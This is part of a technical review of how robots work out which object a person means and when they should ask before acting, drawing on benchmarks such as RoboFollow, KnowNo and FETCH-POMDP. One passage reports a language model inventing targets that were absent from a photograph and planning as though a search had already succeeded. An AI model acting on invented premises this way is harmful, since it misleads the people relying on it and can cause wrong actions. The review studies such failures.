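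Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, designed a benchmark to remove this shortcut. They measure how much a scene leaves open with *scene entropy*. If every task has the same number of demonstrations, this is

H = Σ (Kₛ / K) × log₂ Kₛ

where Kₛ is the number of tasks that share starting scene s, K is the total number of tasks, and the sum runs over all scenes. A scene with one possible task contributes nothing, because log₂ 1 is zero. RoboFollow has 75 tasks in six starting scenes, which gives 3.78 bits, about the same uncertainty as choosing among 14 equally likely tasks. The equivalent for LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, is 0.88 bits, or fewer than two tasks.

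Guo and colleagues also score intent separately from execution. A robot that reaches for the right cube but drops it gets credit for intent, while one that successfully stacks the wrong cube does not. When they gave π0.5 an empty instruction in familiar scenes, its intent score was only about 16% on the two sets of tasks below, so it could not reliably infer the intended task from the scene alone.

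When given the instruction, the best models scored close to 100% in these scenes, even though many tasks were possible. Their scores fell when the researchers swapped the objects' positions, combined familiar words in new ways, or did both.

| Model and how the instruction identified the object | Familiar | Objects swapped | New combination of words | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, by position | 99.1% | 45.5% | 58.0% | 44.9% |
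| π0.5, by colour, size or shape | 100% | 77.5% | 32.4% | 34.2% |
| π0, by position | 98.2% | 0.0% | 4.1% | 15.7% |
| π0, by colour, size or shape | 95.6% | 77.5% | 36.3% | 35.2% |

The drop from 98.2% to zero suggests that π0 had learned to link each phrase to a movement to a fixed place. A model can therefore depend on the instruction without understanding it. RoboFollow uses descriptions, but this kind of link would probably be at least as harmful with "pick up this one", because the phrase stays the same whichever object the person means.

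Better image understanding did not solve the problem. The small vision-language model Qwen3-VL-4B correctly answered 19 of 20 questions about one of the scenes, while the vision-language model inside the trained π0.5 correctly answered three. The intent score of a robot policy built on Qwen3-VL-4B still fell from 67.9% to 6.3% when the objects changed places.

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at where six VLAs first closed the gripper after the requested object had swapped places with another. Five closed it almost exclusively at the requested object's old location, where the other object now was. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the right object in 42 of 200 attempts.

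The researchers then left a scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it. Three of the VLAs still went to the place they had learned for that scene. The others, π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5, went to where the newly requested object had been during training. Both errors can make the robot pick up the wrong object, but a test that checked whether changing the words changed the movement would catch only the first.

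Internally, π0.5 linked the object's name to the correct part of the image even after the object had moved. Zhang and colleagues found that the instruction also had a direct route to the part of the model that generates movements, and that this route pulled the arm towards the old location. Blocking the direct route raised the number of correct reaches from 29 to 64 out of 200, under a stricter count than before. Blocking the route through the image reduced the number to zero.

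The model had therefore often located the right object but reached elsewhere. In a larger test, strengthening the image route and weakening the direct one raised the rate of correct reaches from 22.0% to 52.6% without further training, but the arm still missed the requested object almost half the time.

### The referent is missing and something else takes its place

Suppose someone points at an empty milk carton and says "throw that away", but a full carton hides the empty one from the robot's camera. The full carton fits the gesture and looks like something a person might throw away, so the robot may have low uncertainty about its choice, as with the mug hidden behind the kettle.

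General models sometimes supply a missing referent themselves. In The Yes-Man Syndrome, GPT-5.4 proposed an action for about 90% of the requests for objects that were not in the photograph. Across all the instructions, 430 of its plans involved an invented target. In another 287, the model planned to search for the object, then mistakenly planned the rest of the task as though the search had already succeeded. Searching is a sensible response to a missing object, and the judge did not count a plan that only searched as acting.

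A VLA can act on a substitute target out of habit. In another *LIBERO-PRO* test, researchers removed the salad dressing, and the arm still made its grasping movement where the bottle usually stood. This did no harm because the place was empty, but the swap tests by Zhang and colleagues suggest that many VLAs would have picked up a bottle of cleaning fluid if one had been there.

According to *VLN-NF* (2026), a robot navigating between rooms can settle on a similar object or search indefinitely when its instruction mentions an object that isn't there. Simply letting it answer "not found" can make it give up before it has looked in enough places.

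### A later word inherits the first mistake

People often identify an object once and then call it "it". When a pronoun could refer to several objects, the robot in *Extensible Grounding of Speech for Robot Instruction* (2018) assumes the person means the one mentioned recently, and asks if none was. This is usually sensible, but if the robot has linked an earlier phrase to the wrong object, it will probably link "it" to the same wrong object without asking.

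Suppose a robot resolves 80% of references correctly, and someone says "pick up that bottle" and then "empty it". If the two errors were independent, the robot would get both references wrong 4% of the time. If "it" always copies the earlier choice, the robot gets both wrong 20% of the time. The chance of getting both right also rises, from 64% to 80%, so copying is a good rule overall. But a single mistake now leads to two wrong actions, and the second may do more damage.

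References to earlier conversation can also fail when the robot has made no previous mistake. *REI-Bench* (Jiang, Zhou and Yang, 2025) tested language models that plan household tasks in a simulator. The researchers gave each model a conversation followed by an instruction, and replaced the names of objects with vague phrases. In one example, "the heated one" meant a potato, but the planner chose a plate.

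The table shows the share of all tasks that failed for each reason. In the "most names replaced" version, each object's name appeared only once in the conversation.

| Planning model | Wording | Missed or wrong object | Right object, faulty plan | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Objects named | 7.1% | 47.9% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Instruction vague | 37.0% | 37.1% | 74.1% |
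| GPT-4o-mini | Most names replaced | 46.2% | 29.5% | 75.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Objects named | 22.6% | 30.5% | 53.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction vague | 38.8% | 31.1% | 69.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Most names replaced | 53.9% | 24.0% | 77.9% |

With GPT-4o-mini, vague wording made object errors more than six times as common. Total failures rose much less because other kinds of failure became rarer. This was at least partly because a plan with the wrong object could not also count as a faulty plan for the right one. Jiang and colleagues chose small models that could run on a robot, so larger and newer ones would probably do better. They also left out deictic expressions, which need information from the scene.

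Having the model rewrite the instruction in clear words before planning reduced Llama's object errors from 53.9% to 40.1%. This separates interpretation from planning, but if the rewrite wrongly changes "the heated one" to "the plate", the planner receives a clear instruction to use the wrong object, with no sign that the original was vague.

"The other one" can fail in a different way, because the robot has to identify one object to choose another. Xiao and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter model a written record of how strongly a person had interacted with each object. In 191 of its 194 failures on object-selection tasks, the model chose the wrong objects, typically the one the person had handled most when the instruction asked for the other. Explaining to the model what the record meant, and that "the other one" was the object not selected, raised success on these tasks from 25.4%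 to 73.5%.

### The scene changes before the robot acts

If someone points at one of two identical milk cartons and another person then swaps them, the spot the first person pointed to now holds the wrong carton. The robot can't tell the cartons apart by appearance, so it needs to have tracked the right one during the swap.

Xiao and colleagues identify the object a person meant by tracking every object backwards from the final image to the moment when the person indicated it. Using this tracking, a simple rule of choosing the object that moved the most succeeded on 75.4% of the selection tasks. A 32-billion-parameter model working directly from video frames succeeded on 31.2%. In these tasks, the person often picked up or moved the object, which makes the referent easier to identify than pointing does.

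A robot that relies on a stored map has a similar problem. In *OmniNav* (2026), researchers moved one of the objects a robot had to visit while the robot was partway through its route. The robot deleted the outdated entry from its memory and searched again. This works if the old location is visibly empty, but a similar object there could make the outdated entry seem correct.

*MotorMind* (2026) describes a system that keeps checking the scene as it works. When researchers moved the target or destination during the task, it succeeded in 90% of trials, compared with 70% for the best alternative. When the instruction itself changed partway through, it succeeded in 60%, no better than the best alternative. The gaze experiments by Zuo and colleagues suggest one reason changing targets is hard. After the operator switched cups, the two comparison systems could update the region marked as the target,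 but the new mark was too weak a signal to redirect an arm already moving.

### Why a fluent mistake is hard to notice

A wrong-target action can look like a success unless someone compares it with the request. *I-FailSense* tests how well models make this comparison. It uses recordings of successful robot actions and pairs half of them with a different instruction of the same type. For example, a robot might lift a red block when the instruction asks for the blue one. With one camera view, GPT-4o classified 58% of the recordings correctly, not much better than guessing, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B classified 68% correctly. A model the researchers trained for the task reached 91%, but only 74% at best on recordings of real robots.

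The published scores imply that Qwen2.5-VL-7B accepted 57 of the 97 mismatched actions as successes. GPT-4o accepted only six but rejected 80 of the 106 correct actions. A robot that used GPT-4o as a monitor would often interrupt correct work, so its owner might soon switch the monitor off.

A trained monitor can do better once the action is visible. The monitor in *Guardian* (2025) caught 85% of executions that involved the wrong object, compared with 96% of those where the robot made no progress. When it checked written plans, it caught all those with contradictory steps but only 63% of those with the wrong object. Yet it is better to catch the mistake in the plan, because the robot has not touched anything yet.

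These tests give the monitor an instruction that describes the task in words. With "pick up this one", the monitor must also identify what the person was pointing at. If it takes the referent from the same system that controls the arm, it will approve the action even when the object is wrong, because the robot did pick up the object that the system selected, and only the speaker can notice the error.

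The way researchers score tasks can also hide the mistake. On pointing requests, 44 of the 195 plans from the 32-billion-parameter model counted as successes because they moved the intended objects to the right places, but only nine of those left everything else where it was. In one case, the person had indicated two objects and a destination for each, but the model moved all three objects to the tray.

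### Which mistakes people can undo

The harm from acting on the wrong target depends largely on whether someone can reverse the action and how long they have to do so. The table lists three examples from least to most serious.

| Wrong-target action | How to undo it | When it becomes too late |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching the wrong mug | Ask for the other mug | Rarely, unless the mug breaks or spills |
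| Throwing away the wrong item | Take it out of the bin | When it is soiled or someone empties the bin |
| Handing over the wrong medicine | Give it back | When the person takes it |

Someone who asks for a mug will probably notice a mistake at once, because they are about to use the mug. Someone who asks a robot to clear a desk may not notice that it threw away a document until days later, after the rubbish has been collected. Someone handed the wrong medicine can easily give it back before taking it, but only if they read the label, and they may be relying on the robot because they can't see well enough to do that.

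The size of the error is a poor guide to the harm. Two boxes of tablets on a shelf can be as close together as two mugs, so the same small error in the pointing ray could make the robot pick up the wrong tablets or the wrong mug. The arm would make almost the same movement in both cases, but the wrong tablets could do much more harm.

A follow-up instruction can also turn a reversible mistake into a permanent one. If a robot picks up the wrong letter, its owner can tell it to put the letter back. But if the owner said "pick that up and shred it", they may have only a few seconds to notice that the robot has the wrong one.

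## When a robot should check before acting

Some mistakes are permanent, so a check is most useful before the robot moves. But a robot that checked every request would be slow and tiresome to use, so robots need a rule for deciding when a question is worth asking.

### The ask-or-act rule

The rule compares the expected cost of acting at once with the expected cost of asking first. It uses four numbers:

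- p, the posterior of the best candidate
- W, the cost of acting on the wrong target
- Q, the cost of asking a question, including the delay and the interruption
- e, the chance that the answer misleads the robot, for example because the robot mishears it.

If the robot acts at once, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)W. If it asks, it always pays Q, and it still acts on the wrong target with probability e, so the expected cost is Q + eW. The robot should therefore ask when

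(1 − p)W > Q + eW

In the earlier example with three mugs, mug B had a posterior probability of 0.65. Suppose asking a question carries a penalty of 1 and the answer misleads the robot 5% of the time. A mistake might carry a penalty of 2 if the speaker only wants the mug brought over, but 20 if the speaker wants it thrown away.

| Cost of a wrong action | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of asking | Better choice |
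|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.1 | Act |
| 20 | 7 | 2 | Ask |

The two choices are equally good when W is about 3.3. The evidence about the mugs is the same in both rows, so a single confidence threshold for all actions would be wrong for at least some of them.

The rule can also be written as a threshold for p. The robot should ask when

p < 1 − e − Q/W

With the same Q and e, the threshold is 45% when W is 2, 90% when W is 20 and 94.5% when W is 200. It never goes above 95%, because the answer is wrong 5% of the time. If a robot is 96% sure which box of tablets someone means, it should act under this rule, yet a 4% chance of handing over the wrong medicine is far too high. The robot needs a more reliable check than a spoken answer, such as reading the label, or it should leave the tablets alone.

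The rule assumes the robot simply follows the answer. A robot that weighed the answer against its earlier evidence would be misled less often. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, credit the general approach to Paek and Horvitz, who in 2000 treated conversation as a choice between acting and asking, based on the probability of each possible user intention.

### When the robot is too sure of itself

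The rule produces bad decisions if p is overestimated. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, measured this overestimation in a puzzle task. A person who could see a target pattern told an AI model which of 24 similar pieces to place. Across 554 placements, GPT-4.1 assigned its chosen pieces an average probability of 97%, but only 53% of the placements were correct.

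Suppose a robot used that 97% as p, with W at 20. It would calculate an expected loss of 0.6 from acting, well below the loss of 2 from asking, so it would act. At the true accuracy of 53%, the expected loss from acting is 9.4.

Lowering all the probabilities until their average matched the accuracy reduced the average confidence to 53%, but the adjusted probabilities still did little to show which placements were wrong. A correct placement had higher confidence than an incorrect one about 62% of the time, where chance would give 50%. When the model was asked separately how likely each piece was, the figure was about 65%. A robot with a p of about 0.53 for nearly every request would ask almost every time when W is 20 and almost never when W is 2, regardless of how clear the request was.

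Across three models, adding pieces that resembled the target raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but raised the models' stated uncertainty only slightly. The models' top choice often changed from the right piece to a look-alike, with almost as much confidence. Vague instructions raised stated uncertainty much more. A robot that relied on stated uncertainty might therefore ask about a vague request but pick up the wrong one of two similar mugs without checking.

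A hidden candidate, such as the mug behind the kettle, causes the same problem. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) found that the confidence of these models also did not reliably match their success rates, and proposed two ways to correct it. Its measure covers success at the whole task, so it would not by itself show whether the robot was more likely to choose the wrong object or to fail at grasping the right one.

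### KnowNo: a threshold with a guarantee

One way to deal with unreliable probabilities is to test them on requests whose right answers are known. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) does this with KnowNo, a system for robots that plan with a language model. KnowNo uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of options that includes the right one at a chosen rate.

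KnowNo first has to be calibrated:

1. The researchers collect example situations, 400 in their experiments, and label the right action in each.
2. For each situation, the language model writes four possible actions, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
3. The model gives each option a probability.
4. The system sets a cutoff that the right option's probability reaches in the desired share of examples. For a target of 85%, this is 341 of the 400.

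When a new request arrives, the robot keeps every option whose probability reaches the cutoff. If only one is left, it acts. If there are several, it asks the person to choose. In symbols, the set of remaining options C satisfies

P(right option is in C) ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is the error rate the user will accept, here 15%. Ren and colleagues make the cutoff slightly stricter in practice, so that the guarantee holds with 99% confidence for the particular examples they collected.

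Suppose the cutoff comes out at 0.2. Of the three mugs, B at 65% and C at 34% both pass, so the robot asks. With a cutoff of 0.4, only B passes and the robot picks it up.

The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. If the model often gives the right option a very low probability, the cutoff falls, more options pass and the robot asks more often. In a test with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the last two options regardless of what they were, KnowNo still met its 85% target but asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with PaLM-2L.

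The guarantee assumes that new requests come from the same distribution as the calibration examples, with the same mix of rooms, objects, people and wording. If a robot were calibrated with distinct objects in a laboratory, the guarantee would not hold in a kitchen with a row of identical mugs. *INSIGHT* (2025), which tests ways for a VLA to detect that it needs help, describes matching data as the ideal case and also tests objects and positions absent from the calibration data.

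Ren and colleagues state three further conditions. The person must answer truthfully, the text given to the language model must include the relevant objects, and the robot must be able to carry out the chosen action. The second condition fails if the camera misses a relevant mug, for example. The third did not always hold in their tests with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, where 87% of the plans were right but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks.

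Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee applies only to the average over all requests, so the success rate for one kind of request can be lower. Suppose 80% of requests are for distinct objects and the robot gets 95% of those right, while the other 20% are for look-alikes and it gets 45% of those right. Its overall success rate is 85%, but it fails on more than half of the requests for look-alikes.

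KnowNo also counts every mistake equally toward the allowed error rate, whether the robot fetches the wrong mug or the wrong tablets. To take W into account, a designer could calibrate separate cutoffs for harmless and dangerous actions, with a much smaller ε for the dangerous ones. This would require enough labelled examples of each.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, do not assume that the robot can carry out whatever it chooses. Their system samples several movements, predicts the result of each and has a vision-language model compare descriptions of these results with the instruction. "None of the above" is always an option. If one movement passes the cutoff, the robot makes it, and if several pass, it asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks a person to take over and learns from the correction. Asking "which hole?" would be useless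 in that last case, because the robot cannot yet insert the block into any hole.

### CLARA: clear, ambiguous or infeasible

The ask-or-act rule also assumes that the robot can do what the person wants once it has a correct answer. *CLARA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that checks this by sorting commands into clear, ambiguous and infeasible. In one example, the command is "he looks tired, can you help him?" in a room with a coffee machine. This is clear for a cooking robot, which can make coffee. It is ambiguous for a massage robot, which needs to know more, and infeasible for a cleaning robot.

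CLARA prompts a language model for the robot's next action 15 times, changing the examples in the prompt and the order of the objects each time. If the command is "pick a block" and the answers vary between the yellow, red and blue blocks, CLARA treats the command as uncertain. It then prompts the model to judge whether the robot's abilities are sufficient for the task. If the answer is yes, CLARA classes the command as ambiguous and asks the user a question. If not, it classes the command as infeasible and explains why.

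A command counts as "uncertain" if its disagreement exceeds the 80th percentile of the disagreement measured on clear commands. About one clear command in five would therefore also count as uncertain, and the robot might ask an unnecessary question.

CLARA correctly categorized 71% of 5,222 commands for cooking, cleaning and massage robots when it used the best of three language models, compared with 53% for the best alternative method. It was also right in 89% of 18 set-ups in which a real robot handed over objects. In a simulated block task, letting it ask one question raised success on ambiguous commands by 39 percentage points.

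These figures come from language models that are now old, and the commands contained no gestures. CLARA would also treat a bare "pick that up" as ambiguous even when the gesture was clear, because its text input doesn't include the pointing hand. If the robot has to look for an object that is not yet in view, CLARA tends to treat the command as ambiguous and ask the user, when the robot could go and look.

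### Planning under uncertainty

Besides asking or acting, a robot can often wait for another word, look again or move to get a better view. A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) is a mathematical model for choosing among such actions when the robot cannot directly observe something it needs to know, such as which object the person wants.

The robot keeps a *belief*, which is a probability for each possibility, and updates it as new evidence arrives, like the Bayes filter described earlier. Each action has a reward, which can be negative. The planner predicts the evidence each action might produce, calculates how the belief would change, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. The ask-or-act rule is a simple case in which the robot can ask only one question and then has to act.

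Suppose the robot points at mug B and asks "this one?", and the answer is 99% reliable. A "yes" raises B's probability from 65% to 99.5%. A "no" almost rules out B and raises C's probability from 34% to 97%, because mug A started at 0.4%. The planner can calculate before asking that either answer would be useful.

### FETCH-POMDP: asking only when needed

In 2017, Whitney, Rosen and colleagues, in *Reducing Errors in Object-Fetching Interactions through Social Feedback*, used this approach in FETCH-POMDP, a system for handing objects to people. The robot can pick an item, wait, or point at an item and ask "this one?" The designers gave these actions the following values:

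| Action | Reward |
|---|---|
| Pick the right item | +10 |
| Pick the wrong item | −12.5 |
| Point and ask | −6 |
| Wait | −1 |

Picking the wrong item scores 22.5 points lower than picking the right one, so W is 22.5, and Q is 6. In the model, the person's yes-or-no answers are misleading 1% of the time. If one question settled the matter, the robot would ask under the ask-or-act rule whenever p was below about 72%. This is close to the fixed 70% threshold at which the laboratory's earlier system handed over an object. The real planner looks two actions ahead and can also wait, so it does not follow a single threshold.

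The designers based the values on the number of seconds each action took, then adjusted them to make the robot fast and accurate. The values therefore suit a task in which a mistake, such as choosing the wrong spoon, is only an inconvenience. A robot handling medicine would need a much larger penalty for mistakes.

Sixteen people tested the system with a Baxter robot and six items: two identical bowls, two identical markers and two identical spoons. Half the participants stood 1.22 m from the items, which were 45 cm apart, with identical ones well separated. The others stood 3.2 m away, and the items were 15 cm apart, with identical ones side by side. From that distance, neighbouring items were only about 3 degrees apart, much less than the 8.6-degree spread the model allows for pointing errors, so a gesture could barely distinguish them.

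Each person made 54 requests, 18 with each of three versions of the robot. One version never asked questions. Another always asked at least one and kept asking until it was 95% sure. The third used FETCH-POMDP to decide when to ask.

| Layout | FETCH-POMDP compared with never asking | FETCH-POMDP compared with always asking |
|---|---|---|
| Items far apart | No significant difference in speed or accuracy | 3.28 seconds faster, no significant difference in accuracy |
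| Items close together | 11.1% more accurate, no significant difference in speed | 1.05 seconds faster, no significant difference in accuracy |

Across both layouts, FETCH-POMDP took 2.17 seconds (25%) less than always asking and was 2.1% more accurate on average. When the items were far apart, all three versions were over 97% accurate, so asking questions added time and improved accuracy very little, if at all.

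Whitney and colleagues had expected the robot that always asked to be the most accurate with the close items, but it was slightly less accurate than FETCH-POMDP on average. The difference could be due to chance. They noticed that the speech recogniser repeatedly transcribed "yes" as "hand", so each extra question added a chance of error. The chance of getting an answer wrong in this way is the e in the rule, and it was evidently higher than the 1% in the model. If the recogniser had a 5% chance of getting each answer wrong, it would get at least one of three answers wrong about 14% of the time.

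The study is good evidence about when a robot should ask a question to find the right item quickly. Each trial ended when the robot told the person which item it had chosen, so the study does not test how people would respond after a robot had done something wrong.

### LEGS-POMDP: when the object is out of sight

The item locations are all known in FETCH-POMDP. *LEGS-POMDP* (He, Tellex and Liu, March 2026) presents a system for a robot that may have to search a room first. The robot has to resolve uncertainty about both which object the person means and where that object is.

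Suppose a room contains three identical red cups, and someone points towards the sofa and says "find that cup". The robot divides the room into a grid and gives each square a probability of containing the cup the person means. Squares near the pointing direction start with higher probabilities. If the robot looks behind the sofa and finds no cup, it lowers the probability there and raises it for the other squares. If it sees a red cup far from the pointing direction, it raises that square's probability by less than it would for a cup near the sofa.

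The system combines what the camera sees, the gesture and the words by multiplying their scores:

fit to the evidence ∝ (vision)^a × (gesture)^b × (words)^c

The weights a, b and c control how much each source counts. For the gesture, the system averages the directions from the eye, shoulder and elbow to the wrist and draws a pointing cone around the result. The robot can move, turn, look, or declare that it has found the object, but it cannot ask a question.

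This approach reduces the problem of undetected candidates. The robot allows for some probability that a mug is behind the kettle, even though it has not seen one, so it has a reason to look there before deciding.

The researchers tested the planner in simulated grid worlds of up to 20 by 20 squares, with distracting objects and obstacles.

| What the robot received | Correct object found |
|---|---|
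| Words and gesture | 88.8% |
| Words alone | 71.0% |
| Gesture alone | 61.8% |
| Neither | 48.2% |
| Wrong gesture | 17.0% |
| Wrong words | 9.3% |
| Conflicting words and gesture | 2.4% |

The widely reported success rate of 89% comes from simulation (first row). Brown University's *What can dogs tell us about how robots can locate objects?* attributes a rate of nearly 90% to laboratory tests with a four-legged robot, but the paper describes its robot trials as qualitative and gives no success rate for them. The trials show that the system can run on a real robot, but not how often it would find the right cup.

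The last three rows matter most for deciding when to check. The robot did much worse with a wrong cue than with no cue, and looking around could not correct the mistake, because only the person could tell the robot that it had misread the gesture. A system like this would probably do better if it could ask a question, particularly when the words fit one object better and the gesture fits another.

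### How often people and language models ask

How often people ask for clarification may not be a good guide to how often a robot should. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) examines 100 conversations from a Minecraft building game in which an "architect" who can see the target structure instructs a "builder" who places the blocks. Annotators had marked references that could mean more than one thing.

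The conversations contained 16 ambiguous references to objects in the game world, such as "the red end". The human builders did not ask about any of them. The researchers then gave several language models the same conversations and counted the relevant questions the models asked.

| Builder | Relevant questions about the 16 references |
|---|---|
| People | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B, prompted to reason, with an example | 3 |
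| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 |

The 100 conversations in these games included 182 clarification questions and 218 requests for confirmation, mostly about the task, such as what colour or direction the blocks should be. Builders also often placed the blocks first and then asked "like that?"

This makes sense under the ask-or-act rule. A misplaced block does little harm because the builder can remove it, and the architect is watching and will object. In one game the builder acted on "the previous one", chose wrongly and had to redo the work, which was annoying but harmless. The same habit would be dangerous in a robot told to shred a letter, because shredding can't be undone.

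The comparison probably makes the language models look more willing to ask than they are, because their instructions required them to include a question if anything might be unclear. In Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle task, newer models asked less often than their errors would justify. When they saw the puzzle as images, GPT-4.1 asked on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. Tests by Yeke and colleagues also suggest that models ask too rarely, since robot planners acted on most ambiguous instructions.

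Asking more often does not help if the model asks about the wrong requests. Khebour and Krishnaswamy tested a language model that had not been trained for the task on 2,483 requests from shopping conversations. They gave one point for a right answer and deducted one point for a wrong answer and 0.1 for each question. The model asked on 52% of the requests that needed no question and failed to ask on 74% of the ambiguous ones. It averaged 0.486 points, compared with 0.584 for a model that never asked. The prompt described the model only as a shopping assistant, so it may not have made clear that the goal was to identify the item.

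The researchers then trained a small component to choose between asking a question and giving an answer, and the average rose to 0.940. In nearly every case, it learned to ask whenever more than one candidate was left. This worked because asking had little downside, the simulated user always answered correctly, and the system had a complete list of candidates. A robot in a kitchen can rarely rule out every other object, so the same policy would make it ask almost every time.

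### The case for asking often, and its costs

*Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (Ali, Sieker and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of several languages in which someone in a conversation sought a clarification or correction every 84 seconds on average. A robot that occasionally asked "this one?" would be doing what people already do often. Questions can also prevent many mistakes. In the KnowNo kitchen tests, 62% of the plans were right without help, and 87% were right when the robot asked questions in 67% of trials.

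For every 100 requests, then, 67 questions prevented about 25 wrong plans, or roughly 2.7 questions for each mistake avoided. Asking that often is worthwhile if a wrong action is at least three times as bad as a question, as it usually would be when the robot is throwing things away. It is not worthwhile when the robot is fetching a mug that the person can easily exchange. Many of the kitchen requests were deliberately ambiguous, so ordinary requests would probably need fewer questions.

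Questions also help only if the robot can use the answers. In Ali and colleagues' experiment, a model had to choose one of three coloured grids from a description. Qwen2.5-VL-72B asked about 116 of the items, but only 42% of its questions were relevant to the task. After a person answered or gave a clearer description, its accuracy on those items fell from 77.6% to 74.1%. In the rule, 1 − p was about 0.22 and e about 0.26, so asking was not worthwhile at any value of W. The person's answers were accurate, so the model was at fault. A better model could have a much lower e.

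People can also cause the error. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) warns that people may give wrong or uncertain replies to questions that are hard to answer, and the robot then has to ask more.

In Whitney and colleagues' easy layout, always asking added only 3.28 seconds to a request compared with FETCH-POMDP. Someone who made 50 requests a day would lose less than three minutes. Being interrupted would probably bother people more than the lost time, especially if they had already turned to something else.

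There is much less evidence about whether a robot's questions annoy people. Park and colleagues remark that some users may not welcome too many questions, but they did not measure this. Whitney and colleagues surveyed their participants but report no ratings of annoyance. They found that six of the 16 wrongly believed the robot understood phrases such as "to the left of", and they suggest that asking questions made it seem more capable. Over months of use, people might become irritated or start saying "yes" without looking, which would raise e. A study lasting a few dozen trials cannot show whether this happens.

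Until someone measures Q over a longer period, designers can do more by estimating W for each type of action and reducing it where possible. For example, if a robot put the things it was told to throw away in a box that the owner could check before emptying, W might fall from 20 to 2. With mug B at 65%, the robot could then act without asking.

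## How a robot can check what was meant

Under the ask-or-act rule, a check is worth making if it takes little time and attention (a low Q) and rarely misleads the robot (a low e). Q and e both depend on how the robot checks. The table lists the main ways to check and when each can fail.

| Way of checking | Example | When it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the object | "The blue mug?" | Two objects fit the name, or the robot has recognised the object wrongly |
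| Asking about an attribute | "The red one or the blue one?" | The candidates look alike, or the person can't remember |
| Pointing or looking | "This one?" | Another object is close to the line of the arm or gaze |
| Highlighting | A coloured sphere over the mug in a headset | The mark is out of place, or the person has no headset or screen |
| Moving for a better view | Looking behind the kettle | The scene does not show which object the person wants |
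| Pausing | Holding a letter over the shredder | Nobody is watching |

### Naming the object

If someone says "throw that away" and the robot asks "the milk carton?", the speaker can correct a wrong choice before anything goes into the bin. But if there are two milk cartons, the speaker will say "yes" whichever one the robot has chosen, so the question takes time without preventing a mistake.

The robot must also have recognised the object correctly. In *Embodied Collaborative Referring Expression Generation in Situated Human-Robot Interaction*, Fang, Doering and Chai asked 24 people, each sitting across a table from a small humanoid robot, to work out which of ten everyday objects it was describing. They deliberately gave the robot a weak vision system, which misidentified or wrongly outlined about 73% of the objects. The robot therefore guided people in steps, for example by first asking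 whether they could see a group of two objects on the left.

People identified the right object in 50% of the games when the robot only spoke, and in 76% when it could also point. Accuracy was highest, at 88%, when the robot pointed and listened for a spoken "yes" or "no" after each step. Listening for these replies did not help when the robot couldn't point. Accuracy was then 53% with the replies and 60% when the robot carried on without them, a difference that could be due to chance with 72 games in each condition.

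The researchers also tried using the person's gaze as the reply. With pointing, this gave 72%, lower than the 79% the robot achieved without feedback. A robot that asks "this one?" should therefore not treat a glance at the object as a "yes".

These people had to work out which object the robot meant. Someone answering a clarification question already knows which object they want and only has to judge whether the robot has chosen it, so they may do better.

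### Why "this one?" can be misread

When a robot points at a mug and asks "this one?", the person can misjudge where it is pointing, just as onlookers do when a human points. If two mugs are near the spot it points at, the gesture may be ambiguous, as in the experiments by Alikhani and colleagues.

People may not notice when a robot aims badly. Alikhani and colleagues asked another 480 people to rate how natural the robot's pointing instructions were, from 0 to 5. For one of the two robots, the average rating was 3.63 when the mug lay within the narrowest pointing cone and 3.65 when it lay within the widest. Since poor aim did not look odd to them, people would have little reason to ask the robot to point again.

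If the person misreads the robot's gesture, even a truthful "yes" can mislead the robot. The earlier calculation, in which a "yes" to "this one?" raised the probability of mug B from 65% to 99.5%, assumed that the person always understood the gesture.

Suppose instead that B and C, which started at 34%, are close together and people mistake one for the other 20% of the time. Someone who wants C will then sometimes think the arm is pointing at C and say "yes". The probability of B after a "yes" is

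(0.65 × 0.8) / (0.65 × 0.8 + 0.34 × 0.2) ≈ 88%

The robot would be wrong about one time in nine, while its own calculation put the risk at one in 200.

The person must also be watching the robot when it gestures. *When a robot orients visitors to an exhibit* describes a field trial in which a museum guide robot used words and gestures to direct visitors' attention. The robot's success rate ranged from 27% to 95%, and visitors had trouble when they were not facing it as it gestured. In a kitchen, someone who says "throw that away" and turns back to the sink may answer "yes" to the robot's "this one?" without looking at which object it means.

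A robot can reduce pointing error by pointing from closer to the object. From 10 cm away, an aim that is 5 degrees off misses by less than 1 cm. The robot could also add a description, such as "this one, by the kettle?", which the person can compare with the gesture.

### Highlighting the object in a headset

A mixed-reality headset adds computer graphics to the wearer's view of the room, so a robot can mark an object without moving. Rosen, Whitney and colleagues compared this kind of marking with physical gestures in *Mixed Reality as a Bidirectional Communication Interface for Human-Robot Interaction* (2020). Their system, PVD-POMDP, builds on FETCH-POMDP and also uses the person's gaze.

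Eighty people stood 2 m from a table and asked a robot for one of six items by speaking, pointing and looking. The items were three identical red markers, two identical glasses and a rubber duck, some only 10 cm apart. One group's robot asked no questions and waited until it was confident enough to choose. A second group's robot could ask by looking or pointing at an item, and the third group's robot asked by displaying a sphere over the item in the participant's headset.

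| Measure | No questions | Looking or pointing | Highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right item chosen | 72% | 82% | 93% |
| Average time | 7.6 seconds | 8.1 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
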